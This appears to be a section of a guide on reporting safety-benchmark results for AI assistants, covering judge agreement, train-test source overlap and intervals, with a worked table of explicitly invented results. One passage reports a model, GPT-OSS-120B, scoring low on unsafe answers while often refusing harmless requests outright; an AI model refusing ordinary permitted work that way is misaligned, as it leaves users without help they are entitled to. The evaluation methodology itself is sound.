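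A company deciding whether to release a model needs a rule for using the table of rates. Combining the rates into one number is reasonable if the weights suit the decision. For example, a company choosing an assistant for its own customers could weight each subset by how often its customers make that kind of request. A developer who expects determined attackers might instead set a limit on the rate for every subset. The report should include the table in both cases, because other readers may face different decisions and need other weights.

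### What a report should contain

The main table needs one row for each subset, with its origin, number of prompts, harmful-response rate, 95% interval, judge and overlap with the training sources. The origin can be a short description if the full provenance record is available elsewhere. The interval should account for groups of similar prompts.

A report should include the judge model's instructions as well as its name. Li and colleagues had the model Hy3 judge 236 responses that people had also labeled. Its judgments matched the human labels for 87.29% of responses with general safety instructions and 95.34% with criteria written for each prompt. Agreement can differ between subsets, so people should check some of the judge's labels in each one.

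The overlap column should cover shared sources as well as shared examples. Hu and colleagues found no exact or semantic duplicates between SafeWebWorld's training and test sets, but every source in the test set also supplied training examples. Simple classifiers could also partly predict the correct decision from features such as individual words and templates. A model that scores high on that test might therefore do worse on examples from a new source.

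A second table should report refusals of harmless requests. In the DiagSafe tests, GPT-OSS-120B had consistently low unsafe rates, but Li and colleagues gave most of its responses low usefulness scores and suggest that it often refuses outright.

The sample below continues the invented example of the garden-supply company, which has now trained its assistant on safety data from the same pipeline that wrote its test prompts. SORRY-Bench and BeaverTails-Intent are real, but all the results are invented. One judge, J, labeled every response with the same instructions, and people checked 50 of its labels in each subset.

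| Subset | Origin | Prompts | Rate | 95% interval | Judge (labels people agreed with) | Overlap with training sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pipeline | source model A, one prompt per seed | 200 | 1.0% | 0.3–3.6% | J (50 of 50) | same pipeline as the safety training data, different seeds |
| Role-play pipeline | source model B, ten prompts per seed | 200 | 10.0% | 5.0–19.1% | J (41 of 50) | none found |
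| SORRY-Bench | published set, balanced over 44 topics | 440 | 5.0% | 3.3–7.5% | J (48 of 50) | none found |
| BeaverTails-Intent | BeaverTails prompts that GPT-4o classified as harmful | 500 | 8.0% | 5.9–10.7% | J (47 of 50) | 300 other BeaverTails prompts |
| Customer requests | harmful requests from the company's logs | 50 | 4.0% | 1.1–13.5% | J (46 of 50) | none found |

The pooled rate is 6.2%, the equally weighted rate is 5.6%, and the worst subset's rate is 10.0%. The lowest rate, 1.0%, is weak evidence of how the assistant handles new phrasings, because the assistant was trained on prompts from the same pipeline. The customer requests are the most relevant to actual use, but there are only 50 of them, so their true rate could be above 10%.

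The role-play result is uncertain for two reasons. Its prompts come in groups of ten, so the interval assumes a design effect of 2.8. If the prompts were independent, the interval would narrow to 6.6–14.9%. People also disagreed with nine of the 50 labels they checked, and the interval does not account for this error. If the company had decided in advance not to release an assistant when any interval extended above 15%, it would have to hold this one back despite the pooled rate of 6.2%. Before retraining the assistant, the company should have people label all 200 role-play responses, since some of the 20 that J flagged may be harmless.
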